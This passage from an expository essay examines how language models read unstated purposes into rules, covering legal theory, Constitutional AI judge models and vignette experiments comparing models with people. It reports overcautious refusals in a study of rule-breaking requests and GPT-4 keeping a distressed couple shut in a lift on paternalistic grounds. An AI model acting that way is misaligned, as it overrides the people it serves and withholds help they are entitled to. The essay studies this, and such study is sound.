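# Detecting and measuring the purposes that language models read into rules

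## Rules, their purposes, and what it means to assume one

A restaurant has a rule against dogs. A customer brings in a small dog that lies quietly under the table, and the owner asks a language model whether the customer has broken the rule. The model answers no, because the rule exists to prevent noise and this dog is quiet. The model has assumed a plausible purpose that nobody mentioned. The owner may have been thinking of hygiene or of guests with allergies, and in either case a quiet dog is as unwelcome as a loud one.

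Purpose importation occurs when a model assumes a purpose that neither the rule nor its context states, and that purpose settles or shifts how the model reads the rule. It can change the model's verdict, which is its answer on whether a given case breaks the rule. Detecting it is harder than the restaurant example suggests, because models don't always state the purpose they have assumed, and several other ways of handling a rule look much the same to an observer.

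One of these is using a reason that somebody gave. If the sign reads "no dogs, so that guests can talk in peace", a model that lets a quiet dog in is working from a stated rationale, meaning a reason supplied with the rule. It may be giving that reason too much weight, but it hasn't invented it. People often give a stated rationale less weight. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020), 90% of respondents still said a quiet dog broke the rule after being told that the owner wanted to avoid nuisance. Cases where the context only makes a purpose likely are harder to classify. Most restaurants dislike noise, so preventing noise is a reasonable guess at the rule's purpose, but it is still a guess and the definition covers it.

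A model may also have to decide what a vague word covers, such as whether "dog" includes a wolf hybrid. Ordinary usage or a comparison with typical dogs might answer that without any view about the ban's purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to "minimize harm", which a model could read as covering only physical harm or emotional and reputational harm too. If the model picks the narrow reading because it thinks people normally use the word that way, it has settled a vague word, but if it does so because it supposes the author cared about bodily safety, it has imported a purpose. The two overlap, and they differ in the model's reason for choosing the reading.

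A model might also make an exception on moral grounds, such as admitting a guide dog because turning away a blind customer would be wrong, without inferring why the owner banned dogs. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes the justification behind one rule, which is a single consideration, from a decision "all things considered", which takes into account everything the decision-maker thinks relevant. He concedes that this distinction can break down, because a rule's justification serves a deeper justification of its own, and a reader who keeps asking what each one is for will end up weighing everything.

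### Where words and purpose come apart

Schauer's account of rules explains why the assumed purpose matters so much. A rule applies to a class of cases, and that class only roughly matches the rule's purpose. Legislators who set the minimum driving age at sixteen want responsible drivers on the road, but they know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults don't.

Suppose the purpose of a restaurant's "no dogs" rule is to prevent noise. A silent dog is then an over-inclusive case, because the rule forbids it even though it doesn't undermine the purpose. A squealing pig is an under-inclusive case, because the rule allows it even though it does undermine the purpose. Both labels depend on the purpose. If the owner cares about hygiene instead, the silent dog is a case the rule was meant to catch. So when nobody has stated a purpose, the rule's text cannot show which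 cases are over-inclusive, and a reader who calls a case over-inclusive has already assumed a purpose.

An assumed purpose can lead a model to narrow a rule or to widen it. The model in the restaurant narrowed the rule from dogs to noisy dogs. A model that told the pig's owner he had broken "no dogs" would be widening it. Schauer, who uses a well-behaved guide dog as an example of narrowing and bears and pigs as examples of widening, observes that narrowing seems to claim less authority. A police officer who declines to enforce a ban looks more modest than one who extends it. But Schauer doubts that this contrast holds in general. It depends on whether one thinks wrongly using power is worse than wrongly failing to use it, and on how strongly one presumes that an author who named one thing meant to leave the others out. Narrowing a rule allows something its owner forbade, while widening it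 blocks something the owner never forbade, and which is worse will depend on the rule.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can read a rule without assuming a purpose, mostly using one invented example. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids an automobile, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. He argued that people could not use general words to lay down rules unless a word like "vehicle" had some standard instance that nobody doubts. He accepted that logic cannot settle cases in the penumbra. Someone has to decide whether the roller skates count, and Hart left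 room for purpose here, because he thought a sound decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Lon Fuller, whose reply appeared alongside Hart's article, thought the core was an illusion. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) agreed that some cases look easy, but argued that this is because every plausible purpose gives the same result. Whether the park rule protects quiet or protects people on foot from injury, a noisy automobile has to stay out, and the reader knows this "without thinking". He then asked what Hart would do with a military truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial.

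Fuller's second, better example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in any railway station. The police arrest a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and snoring. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fines the second man and frees the first has been unfaithful to the law. The judge would be using an unwritten purpose, keeping people from using the station as a bedroom, to narrow the rule so that it excludes the passenger and to widen it so that it covers the man with the blanket.

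Schauer (2008) returned to the dispute fifty years later in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. He points out that the truck is an unclear example, because some people would deny that a truck fixed to a pedestal is still a vehicle. The snoring passenger is a clearer one, because he was physiologically asleep, so the rule's words really do conflict with a sensible result. Schauer also uses Fuller's truck against him. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought the vehicle rule was relevant. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle and the poppies aren't, so the rule's words had meaning before anyone asked about its purpose.

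That seems right about language, and it counts against the strong claim that words alone never settle what a rule covers. It is a weaker objection to Fuller's other point, that knowing what the words cover doesn't tell a judge what to do when the result is silly. Schauer describes such cases as failures of law rather than of language. In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could identify the core of a rule by its purpose or its author's intent instead of its wording. On Schauer's reading, the remaining disagreement about the concept of law is whether reading for purpose is necessary. Fuller held that it belongs to anything properly called law, while Hart held that it is one option a legal system may adopt.

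### Textualism and purposivism

Lawyers have the same disagreement, under the names textualism and purposivism. Textualism is the view that a rule's words, in their ordinary meaning and context, settle what it covers. Purposivism is the view that readers should interpret a rule so that it serves its purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), which writes background reports for the US Congress, both camps believe that judges should interpret the law Congress made and not make their own. They disagree about what loyalty to Congress requires. In *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*, Manning (2006) describes the traditional purposivist argument that Congress passes statutes to achieve some aim, so judges should put a law's purpose above its wording when the two conflict. Textualists answer that the text is what Congress enacted, and that judges have a duty to give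 effect to it where it is clear.

The main argument for following a rule's purpose is that following its words sometimes leads to bad results. Rule-makers can't foresee every case, and few people would want to fine the man who dozed off waiting for a late train. There are several arguments for following the text. It takes less time and effort than working out the best result in each case, and it may produce fewer mistakes overall if the people deciding are biased or bad at judging consequences. People who disagree about aims can still agree on a wording and plan around it. Following the text also limits the power of those who apply the rules. Schauer's 2008 article accepts occasional bad results in exchange for denying judges, bureaucrats and police officers the authority to rewrite rules to serve what they think best, perhaps mistakenly. This argument largely applies to models too, because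 a model that interprets every rule by its purpose takes some of the decision away from whoever wrote the rule.

Both views are more complicated than their slogans suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* notes that textualist judges may look at a statute's context to see how the law operates. This sometimes comes close to asking what problem Congress was trying to solve. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) counts at least twelve categories of analytical choice that textualists face in hard cases. So a model told to "just apply the words" still has many choices to make.

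Purpose importation therefore can't be an error by definition. If Fuller is right, a reader who assumed no purpose could not understand the restaurant's rule, so a model that supplies one where the owner was silent is doing what any reader must. A textualist would call this overreach, at least where the words are clear, and a quiet dog is clearly a dog. On Hart's later position, the answer depends on what is expected of readers in the system in question. The owner has good reason to object if she wants a rule that nobody argues with at the door, but little if she wants staff to use their judgment. Purposivists can also object if the model has supplied the wrong purpose. An experiment may be able to establish that a model imported a purpose, but deciding whether it should have requires a further argument about what the rule's author was entitled to expect.

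### Why the question arises for language models

Developers increasingly govern language models with rules written in ordinary prose. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of such instructions. The company that built the model sets baseline rules, a business that deploys it adds its own, and the person using it may add standing preferences. These parties don't fully see one another's constraints, so a model can easily encounter a rule whose author is absent and left no explanation. Neumann and colleagues also warn policymakers, who have begun to treat these texts as something to regulate, that controlling the text doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour.

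Developers also use written principles in training. He and colleagues take as their main example Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which people write a list of principles (the "constitution") and models do much of the work of applying it. In the first phase, a model trained to be helpful answers a range of potentially harmful requests. A separate copy criticises each answer using one principle, and the original model revises the answer. This repeats for several rounds, with a principle drawn at random each time. The developers then train a new model on the revisions and a selection of ordinary helpful prompts. In the second phase, the new model produces pairs of answers, and a model acting as judge picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle. Reinforcement learning then uses the judge's choices to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

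A model has to interpret the principle, which someone else wrote, both when it writes the criticism and when it picks the better answer. A judge model is any language model that decides whether a response or action complies with a rule. He and colleagues write its verdict as J(s, T(C)), where s is the situation, C is the set of rules, and T is the interpretive strategy, the way of reading that turns the rules as written into the rules as applied. An assumed purpose would be part of T. The developer writes C and can inspect the verdict, but when nobody has specified T, each model uses its own. The five open models that He and colleagues tested leaned towards broad readings overall.

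Courts can consult committee reports and debates for evidence of what a legislature wanted, but He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI keeps no comparable record of what the drafters meant. One of its principles favours the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and they observe that a model could read this as permission to be paternalistic towards the user. The developer would have trouble noticing, because the judge model's choice between two answers records which one it preferred but not what purpose it read into the principle. Training then pushes the new model towards the principle as the judge model read it. If the judge model had consistently read "no dogs" as "no noisy dogs", the new model would tend to learn the narrower rule, even though the written constitution would still contain "no dogs".

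## What a verdict can and cannot reveal about an assumed purpose

A single verdict reveals very little about whether the model assumed a purpose. The model could answer that the customer broke "no dogs", or that he didn't, because it assumed a purpose or because of several other processes. To show that it assumed a purpose, a researcher has to find a pattern across many verdicts that the other processes would not produce.

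### Other causes of the same verdict

If a model says that the customer with the quiet dog did not break the rule, it may have assumed that the owner wanted to prevent noise, or it may have settled on a particular sense of a word. *Speaking of Language* (2026), which discusses legal interpretation as a problem about meaning, uses the park rule as its example and asks whether "vehicle" covers skateboards. Word sense is a good explanation for a verdict on a skateboard but a poor one for a verdict on a quiet dog, because "dog" clearly covers quiet dogs. Cases that the words clearly cover are therefore better evidence about purposes.

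The model might also be judging the customer, as people do when they apply rules. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations*, reported six vignette experiments with 2,473 participants. Moral views of the rule's purpose affected the verdicts, but so did what the person in the story knew and whether that person was to blame for something irrelevant. These appraisals helped explain why participants departed from the literal wording. A model trained on human writing could plausibly do the same, and excuse a polite customer for something it would condemn in a rude one.

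General caution will often have the opposite effect, leading a model to treat a rule as binding. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond to users who want help getting round a rule. In most of the 1,290 cases there was a good reason to break it, such as an authority with no right to impose it or an unfair application. Models refused 75.4% of these requests across 18 configurations. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases, so many of the refusals came from models that had noticed the problem. Helping someone break a rule is different from judging whether they broke it, but similar caution could lead a model to report that a quiet dog breaches a "no dogs" rule even if the model assumes the rule is meant to prevent noise. The verdict would then hide that assumption.

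A model's answering habits can also affect its verdict. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas and found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action that endorsed. People showed no such tendency. If the question is "Did the customer break the rule?", this habit looks the same as leniency. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

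The model may also have barely used the rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested five models on compliance cases from 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains, with and without the rule. Deleting the rule changed the verdict only about 5% of the time. The four general-purpose models were right on 90–92% of the cases with the rule present, but that accuracy is not evidence that they relied on it. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the small change mostly to easy cases, in which the answer is clear from the facts alone. (They also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so in some trials the model may never have seen the important clause.) A model that clears the quiet dog could likewise be reacting to the description of a well-behaved animal.

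Finally, there is chance. Most deployed models sample their answers, and the same prompt may get a different verdict on the next run.

### The couple in the lift

An anecdote from He and colleagues shows how hard these causes are to separate afterwards. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by failing to act. In the scenario, an earlier passenger has reported a deadly virus outbreak and a government order to stay indoors. A couple who seem unaware of this get in and insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 chose to close the doors and not move.

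The researchers then told it that eight hours had passed and the couple had been yelling for help. It kept the doors shut. After another eight hours one passenger was crying, and it still kept them shut, though it now suggested using any communication system to call for assistance. (The article's main text says that the model eventually released the couple, but the dialogue printed in its appendix ends with them still inside.)

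GPT-4 may have read a paternalistic purpose into the First Law, such as keeping people alive regardless of what they want, but its decision does not establish this. The law explicitly mentions harm through inaction, so a model that took "harm" to mean mainly illness and injury could reach the same decision without any view about what the law is for. GPT-4 did, however, consider whether confinement was itself a harm, and judged it the lesser one. It also cited the government's order, although none of the three laws requires a robot to obey governments, so caution or deference to authority may have influenced the decision. The prompt offered only four actions, and explaining the outbreak to the couple was not among them. The evidence also comes from a single conversation, and the refusals at eight and sixteen hours are not independent evidence, because GPT-4's earlier answers were in its context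 and it may simply have stuck to them.

GPT-4's explanation doesn't settle which purpose it assumed, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. Rerunning the scene with the laws' purpose stated would help. One version could say that the laws exist to keep people alive, and another that they exist to stop machines from controlling people. If GPT-4 shut the doors in the first version and opened them in the second, its choice when no purpose was stated would be some evidence of the purpose it had assumed.

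### Comparing four conditions

In the restaurant example, the researcher likewise keeps the rule ("no dogs") and the case (a small dog lying quietly under the table) fixed, and changes only the information the model gets about how to read the rule. The rates below are invented, and each is the share of runs in which the model's verdict is that the customer broke the rule.

| Condition | What the model sees besides the rule and the case | Rate of "rule broken" |
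|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | 0.60 |
| Words-only | An instruction to apply the words and assume no purpose | 0.95 |
| Rationale A | "The rule exists to prevent noise" | 0.25 |
| Rationale B | "The rule exists to protect guests with allergies" | 0.97 |

The two rationales have to call for opposite verdicts on the case, as they do here. Everything else in the prompt, including any other rules, has to stay the same. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, between 64.9% and 78.9% of rules got significantly different verdicts when they appeared inside a full set of rules than when alone.

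A simple measure then locates the silent condition between the words-only condition and rationale A. It is only an illustration and has no standing in the literature:

(silent − words-only) ÷ (rationale A − words-only)

With the invented rates, the score is (0.60 − 0.95) ÷ (0.25 − 0.95) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the model treats the unexplained rule as it does when told to apply only the words, and a score of 1 means that it treats the rule as it does when told that the purpose is noise. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model gives the noise purpose half weight in every run, but a model that fully assumed that purpose in half its runs and ignored purpose in the rest would also average 0.60.

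The high words-only rate counts against several of the rival explanations. If ordinary usage excluded quiet dogs from "dog", or if the model answered at random or nearly always answered "no", that rate should have been low too.

The allergy condition tests whether any stated reason would make the model more lenient, perhaps by making the rule look more negotiable. Without this condition, that could explain the drop from 0.95 to 0.25. But the rate with the allergy rationale is 0.97, which shows that the content of the reason matters. This result also counts against the idea that the model just approves of well-behaved dogs and their owners, because that approval should have lowered the allergy rate too. That idea isn't fully ruled out, since a dog that makes other guests ill may also make its owner look worse. To check, the researcher could give the customer an unrelated fault, such as an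 unpaid parking fine, and see whether the silent rate changes.

The results in all four conditions could also come from a model that is unsure only when nobody has told it how to read the rule, and that answers "no" when it is unsure. The researcher can test this by also asking whether the customer complied with the rule. A model that defaults to "no" would then find more breaches, because "no" would now mean that the customer broke the rule.

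A model can score near 0 even if it has assumed a purpose. On the quiet dog, the allergy purpose and the bare words lead to the same verdict, so a model that assumed an allergy purpose in every run would score about 0, as would a model that assumed nothing. Testing a quiet cat would help distinguish the two, because the words and the noise purpose both allow it but the allergy purpose counts against it. If the model objects to the cat in the silent condition but not in the words-only condition, it has probably widened the rule to protect people with allergies.

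The published work most similar to this design is the test of default leanings by He and colleagues. They asked each judge model for a verdict with no interpretive instruction, with a "Narrow" instruction modelled on textualism, and with a "Broad" one modelled on purposivism. They kept only the scenarios where Narrow and Broad gave opposite verdicts and recorded which one the uninstructed verdict matched. The Narrow instruction could serve as a words-only condition almost unchanged, because it asks what a reasonable person would conclude from the plain language "without inferring any additional purpose". The Broad instruction, however, tells the model to serve the principle's purpose without saying what that purpose is. So the test can show that a model's default reading resembles a purposive one, but it can't show which purpose the model supplied. The prompts with an instruction also begin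 by telling the model that many rules contain ambiguities a judge must resolve. The uninstructed prompt omits this remark, which could account for some of the difference between conditions.

### Problems with the measure

The formula becomes unreliable when stating a rationale hardly changes the verdict, because it divides by a number close to zero. This may well happen. In the experiment by Struchiner and colleagues, people who knew the owner's purpose were hardly less likely to say that the quiet dog broke the rule, and Engel and McAdams found only small effects when they varied the purpose given to a language model. Suppose the words-only rate is 0.95 and the noise rationale only lowers it to 0.90. A silent rate of 0.93 gives a score of 0.4, and a silent rate of 0.91 gives 0.8. With a few hundred runs, a difference of 0.02 in the silent rate could easily arise by chance.

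The best response is to report the two differences separately and to calculate the ratio only when the lower one exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. The rates themselves also matter. If the words-only and noise rates are both high, the purpose has little effect on the model's verdicts even when stated. If both are low, the model may be reading the rule as a ban on noise even when told not to. That would be the most persistent form of purpose importation, and the formula would give no usable result.

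Researchers could also select cases in which the rationale does change the verdict. Sadhu and colleagues made a similar selection, looking only at cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In those cases, swapping in a rule from an unrelated domain changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, compared with roughly 8% to 12% across all cases for the general-purpose models. Models evidently do use rules when the facts alone don't reveal the answer. But part of that increase comes from the selection, since a swap removes the right rule just as a deletion does. A score from hand-picked cases may not hold for the rest. Results also depend on the dataset, and one of the models changed its verdicts three to four times as often on two other legal benchmarks.

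The words-only instruction can also inflate the score, because a model told to ignore purposes may become more literal than any sensible reader, including textualists, who read words in context. If a natural reading without a purpose would have given a rate of 0.80, and the instruction raised it to 0.95, then the correct score is (0.60 − 0.80) ÷ (0.25 − 0.80), or about 0.36 instead of 0.5. Researchers can check for this with a few absurd cases, such as a customer who brings in a porcelain dog. A model that reports a breach there is too literal to serve as a baseline. Researchers can also vary the instruction's wording and see whether the rate changes.

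People who side with Fuller will object to the words-only baseline. If understanding a rule always involves some idea of what it is for, no instruction can produce a reading without a purpose, and the baseline only measures how the model behaves when told to pretend the rule has none. This objection has some indirect support. *Speaking of Language* notes that scholars dispute the neutrality that textualists claim for their principles. He et al. warn that leaving out the interpretive instruction doesn't give a neutral baseline either, because the models have leanings of their own.

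This objection seems correct, but most of the measurement is still usable. The researcher can drop the words-only condition and place the silent rate between the rates for the two stated purposes: (0.60 − 0.97) ÷ (0.25 − 0.97), or about 0.51. This ratio measures how closely the model's reading of the unexplained rule resembles its reading of a noise rule as opposed to an allergy rule. It assumes nothing about purpose-free reading and avoids the problem of excessive literalism. However, it cannot show that the model added a purpose to a text that had none. A follower of Fuller would not need that evidence, since on his view every reader supplies a purpose and the useful question is which one. A textualist would need it, and so has to rely on the words-only condition despite its faults.

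The last difficulty is that the researcher chose the candidate purposes. The owner may have banned dogs because some guests are afraid of them, and a small dog lying quietly under a table frightens hardly anyone. A model that assumed this purpose would allow the dog, and the measure would wrongly count that verdict as evidence that the model had assumed the noise purpose. It helps to collect candidate purposes from people who haven't seen the cases, and from the model in separate conversations, and then to pick cases where those purposes lead to different verdicts. A huge, silent dog is a problem if the purpose is to avoid frightening guests but not if it is to prevent noise, and the reverse is true of a tiny dog that never stops barking. No list of purposes will be complete, so a good score for the noise purpose means that it fits the verdicts better than the other purposes tested.

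### Why many runs of one rule are not enough

A researcher can easily run a prompt thousands of times, but those runs still test only one rule, such as "no dogs". With 10,000 runs, the researcher could estimate the silent rate for the quiet dog to within about one percentage point, but would learn almost nothing about how the same model reads "no shoes" or "minimize harm".

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, show how much results can depend on the materials. In their first study, they ran each of four models 240 times and collected up to 3,840 ratings per model, but these covered only four rules. Half the runs used new stories written to match the old ones closely. In one pair, a blind man with a guide dog became a disabled man with a service dog. The ratings measured agreement, on a seven-point scale, that the person broke the rule.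 Violating the rule's text raised them by 3.08 to 4.2 points in the old stories but by only 2.62 to 3.54 points in the new ones. Human participants' ratings shifted in the same direction, though less. More runs with the old stories would not have revealed this difference. Nunes and colleagues always stated the rule's purpose, so their figures measure the weight of text and purpose rather than importation, but the same sensitivity to materials would affect a silent condition.

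Repeated runs of one model also do not resemble a sample of people. Nunes and colleagues tuned each model's randomness to match human variation as closely as possible. Even so, the typical spread of ratings for the same story was 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 among the models. Some models gave identical answers to some stories every time, so repeating those runs added no information.

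Leanings can even reverse from one rule to the next. He and colleagues tested 56 rules, and although their five judge models leaned broad on average, most of them leaned narrow on a rule against harming or offending any non-western cultural tradition. On a rule to "minimize existential risks for humanity", the broad reading dominated entirely. A study that used only the first rule would have got the general tendency backwards. So a researcher who can collect 4,000 verdicts will learn more about a model from 100 rules, with ten runs in each of the four conditions, than from a single rule with a thousand runs in each. Ten runs are too few to give any one rule a stable ratio, so it would be better to average the differences across rules before dividing.

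## Experiments that set a rule's words against its purpose

Researchers who study how people apply rules have mostly kept the information fixed and changed the case. They tell every participant what the rule says and what it is for, and then describe someone who may have broken it. The person's behaviour either goes against the rule's words or doesn't, and either defeats its purpose or doesn't, which makes four kinds of case. Nunes and colleagues use these four for a restaurant whose owner has posted "No Dogs Permitted" to prevent interruptions by unruly pets:

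| Case | Against the words? | Against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Joe brings his unruly pet dog | Yes | Yes |
| Derek, who is blind, brings his well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| Bill brings his naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Steve and some colleagues have a meeting over dinner | No | No |

Derek's guide dog is the over-inclusive case, and Bill's monkey is the under-inclusive one. Joe and Steve are controls. Joe broke the rule and Steve didn't, whether judged by its words or its purpose, so a reader who answers otherwise has probably misunderstood the story. After each story, participants say whether the person broke the rule, often by rating their agreement from 1 to 7.

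The text effect is the average rise in the rating when behaviour breaks a rule's words, and the purpose effect is the average rise when it breaks the rule's purpose. In the first experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, Irish students on an introductory law course judged four rules. When the rules had morally good purposes, the average ratings were 1.62 for behaviour that broke neither the words nor the purpose, 4.55 for behaviour that broke only the words, 3.96 for only the purpose and 6.25 for both. The text effect is ((4.55 − 1.62) + (6.25 − 3.96)) ÷ 2 = 2.61, and the purpose effect is ((3.96 − 1.62) + (6.25 − 4.55)) ÷ 2 = 2.02.

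A strict textualist would have a purpose effect of zero, and someone who cared only about purpose would have a text effect of zero. The students as a group were in between. These averages can't be used to tell whether each student compromised or whether some went by the words and others by the purpose.

### How people weigh the two

When a rule's words and purpose conflict, people usually give more weight to the words. In an experiment by Struchiner and colleagues, 200 volunteers judged rules about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. They found a violation in about 93% of cases that went against both words and purpose, 62% of cases that went against only the words (over-inclusive), 22% of cases that went against only the purpose (under-inclusive) and 4% of cases that went against neither. Participants with legal training gave similar answers, finding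 a violation in 58% of over-inclusive cases and 25% of under-inclusive ones.

The park rule was an exception because its over-inclusive case involved a toy car. Most participants didn't think a toy car was a car, so for them the rule's words and purpose didn't conflict. The researchers could tell because they had also asked whether the case broke the rule's text. Without that question, a disagreement about what "car" means would have looked like a preference for purpose.

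*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports a survey experiment in 15 countries in which people tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries, because moral views of the behaviour influenced verdicts more in some than in others. Legal experts were more textualist than laypeople because they were more willing to set their moral views aside. A two-player game suggested that textualism appeals to people partly because it helps them coordinate. When players had an incentive to give matching answers but couldn't communicate, they kept closer to the literal meaning, which gave them an obvious point to agree on.

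It is less clear that the purpose effect measures respect for purposes. Struchiner and colleagues also asked 272 people about various visitors to a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. People gave a quiet dog and a guide dog similar ratings on whether each was a dog (6.10 and 6.45 out of 7) and whether it bothered other customers (2.58 and 2.52). Yet 90% said the quiet dog broke the rule, and only 48% said the guide dog did. Because the ratings were so similar, neither the rule's words nor its stated purpose can explain this gap of 42 percentage points. Participants presumably thought it wrong to turn away a blind customer. The guide dog is the standard example of a case that this rule's words cover but its purpose does not, so some of what the design counts as attention to purpose is probably a moral exception.

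Flanagan and colleagues tested this by giving some rules evil purposes. One group read that a king had imposed a speed limit to make the roads safer, and another that he had done it to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Defeating a good purpose raised the ratings by 2.02 points, but defeating an evil one raised them by only 0.35, which was not statistically significant. Participants knew the purpose equally well in both groups, and their own disapproval of the behaviour statistically accounted for the difference.

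In their next experiment, all the purposes were good, but some of the rule-breakers had an unrelated fault. For example, a guide dog's owner cruelly carried the animal in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation, which made the owner no more of a nuisance to other diners. Across four rules, faults of this kind raised the rating of over-inclusive cases from 2.60 to 4.37. The increase shrank to about 0.7 points in a third experiment, where participants could condemn the person in a separate answer.

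The choice of questions can also shift the balance between a rule's words and its purpose. When Struchiner and colleagues asked 364 people about violations without also asking about blame, over-inclusive and under-inclusive cases got nearly the same rating (3.46 and 3.54 out of 7). When they added a question about whether the person was morally blameworthy, the over-inclusive rating rose to 4.58 and the under-inclusive one barely changed, at 3.45. The extra question may have led people to separate rule-breaking from blame, or given them another way to express their moral view. In either case, researchers comparing a model with people need to ask both exactly the same questions.

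People also become more literal when they have longer to decide. Flanagan and colleagues had 359 participants either answer within four seconds or wait at least fifteen. In over-inclusive cases, 52% of those who hurried found a violation, compared with 67% of those who waited. In under-inclusive cases, the shares were 43% and 26%. Those who waited could also reread the story and had to explain their answers briefly in writing, so the groups differed in more than time. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that people have a quick moral reaction to the incident, and that the rule's text influences their judgment more when they reflect.

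### Purposes that people could have guessed

The human results most relevant to importation come from Flanagan and colleagues' last two experiments, with 404 and 1,204 participants. Each rule had two possible purposes, one easy to guess from the text and one hard. For example, a ban on phones in class was meant either to make students pay attention or to reduce envy over accessories. To check this difference, the researchers asked 78 other people how likely each purpose was. The ratings averaged 77.5% for the easy purposes and 33.6% for the hard ones.

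In the first of the two experiments, participants rated violations on a four-point scale. Defeating a rule's purpose raised the rating by 1.52 points when the purpose was easy to guess, but by only 0.82 when it was obscure. The effect of breaking the rule's words didn't differ reliably between easily guessed and obscure purposes. People judged over-inclusive cases to be clearer violations than under-inclusive ones when the purpose was obscure, and the reverse when it was easy to guess. A student who texted on her smartwatch, which the ban on phones didn't mention, could therefore look more like a rule-breaker than one who had used a phone harmlessly.

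This effect depended on whether the person in the story could have worked out the purpose. What they actually knew made no detectable difference in either experiment, although the abstract attributes the effect to the person's "epistemic state". Flanagan and colleagues explain the effect in terms of fairness, since it seems harsh to hold someone to a purpose that nobody would guess. They also mention that people may see guessable purposes as more important, and paying attention in class does matter more than preventing envy over accessories.

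The experiments don't exclude another possible explanation. A reader who learns that a ban on shoes exists to reduce noise may still think about clean floors, the usual reason for such bans. People would then be reading a purpose into the rule even when given a different one, and the two purposes would compete. A researcher could test this with a guest in muddy, soft-soled shoes, who makes no noise but dirties the floor. If people (or models) knew that the rule was about noise but still judged that guest more severely than one in clean, soft-soled shoes, the unstated purpose would be a likely cause. But muddy shoes also attract general disapproval, so the test would need a check for that.

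In the second experiment, the guessable purpose made people more lenient about over-inclusive cases even when they had only four seconds to answer, and the effect was slightly weaker after a forced delay. Taking account of a rule's obvious purpose therefore doesn't seem to require much deliberation.

### The same cases put to language models

Nunes and colleagues put cases like these to 13 language models in five experiments. They report that an earlier study by Almeida and others found that models' verdicts on such cases correlated very highly with people's. But the stories in that study had been online before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating memorised patterns. The study also found that a model's answers vary less than a human sample's, which exaggerates effect sizes.

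The researchers wrote new stories in case the models had memorised the old ones. In the restaurant story, the sign became "Dogs are forbidden", its purpose became stopping noisy pets from disturbing customers, and a squawking parrot replaced the naughty monkey. They finished collecting data in January 2025, and none of the four models in the first experiment (Llama 3.2 90b, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o) was trained on data from after May 2024. They also recruited 115 new people to judge the same cases.

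To deal with the lack of variation, they adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its next word. They generated ten responses at each of ten temperatures per model and compared the spread of ratings for each story with the spread among people. For each model, they kept the temperature with the smallest average squared difference between the two spreads. The chosen temperatures ranged from 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus to 1.8 for GPT-4o, which suggests that using a single temperature for all models would have distorted the comparison.

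Both a rule's text and its purpose influenced every model, on the old stories and the new ones. The purpose effect ranged from 1.7 to 2.56 points on the old stories and from 2.43 to 3.19 on the new ones, while the text effect was smaller on the new ones. On the old stories, every model's text effect was larger than the largest purpose effect, but on the new ones the two ranges overlapped. So whether models put a rule's words clearly ahead of its stated purpose depended partly on which set of stories they read, although the two sets were supposed to be equivalent.

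The human text effect also fell, from 3.08 to 2.78. Nunes and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and they take the shared decline as evidence that models respond to subtle features of a case much as people do. It is some evidence, but the human change was tiny (it explained less than 0.1% of the variance) and the models' changes were much larger. The researchers don't identify the cause. Memorised patterns could have made models more literal on the old stories, which would account for part of their larger shift. The new wording may also have made the purpose easier to apply, since a squawking parrot more obviously falls under a concern about noisy pets than a naughty monkey does under one about "interruptions".

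The second experiment tested whether these results depended on the prompt. It used four newer and mostly smaller models: Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers used four versions of the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a model gets before the question. Two were short, and two were longer and had detailed formatting rules. The researchers also reversed the rating scale in half of the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree". This would reveal whether a model tended to answer 6 or 7 whenever a dog was mentioned, regardless of what those numbers meant.

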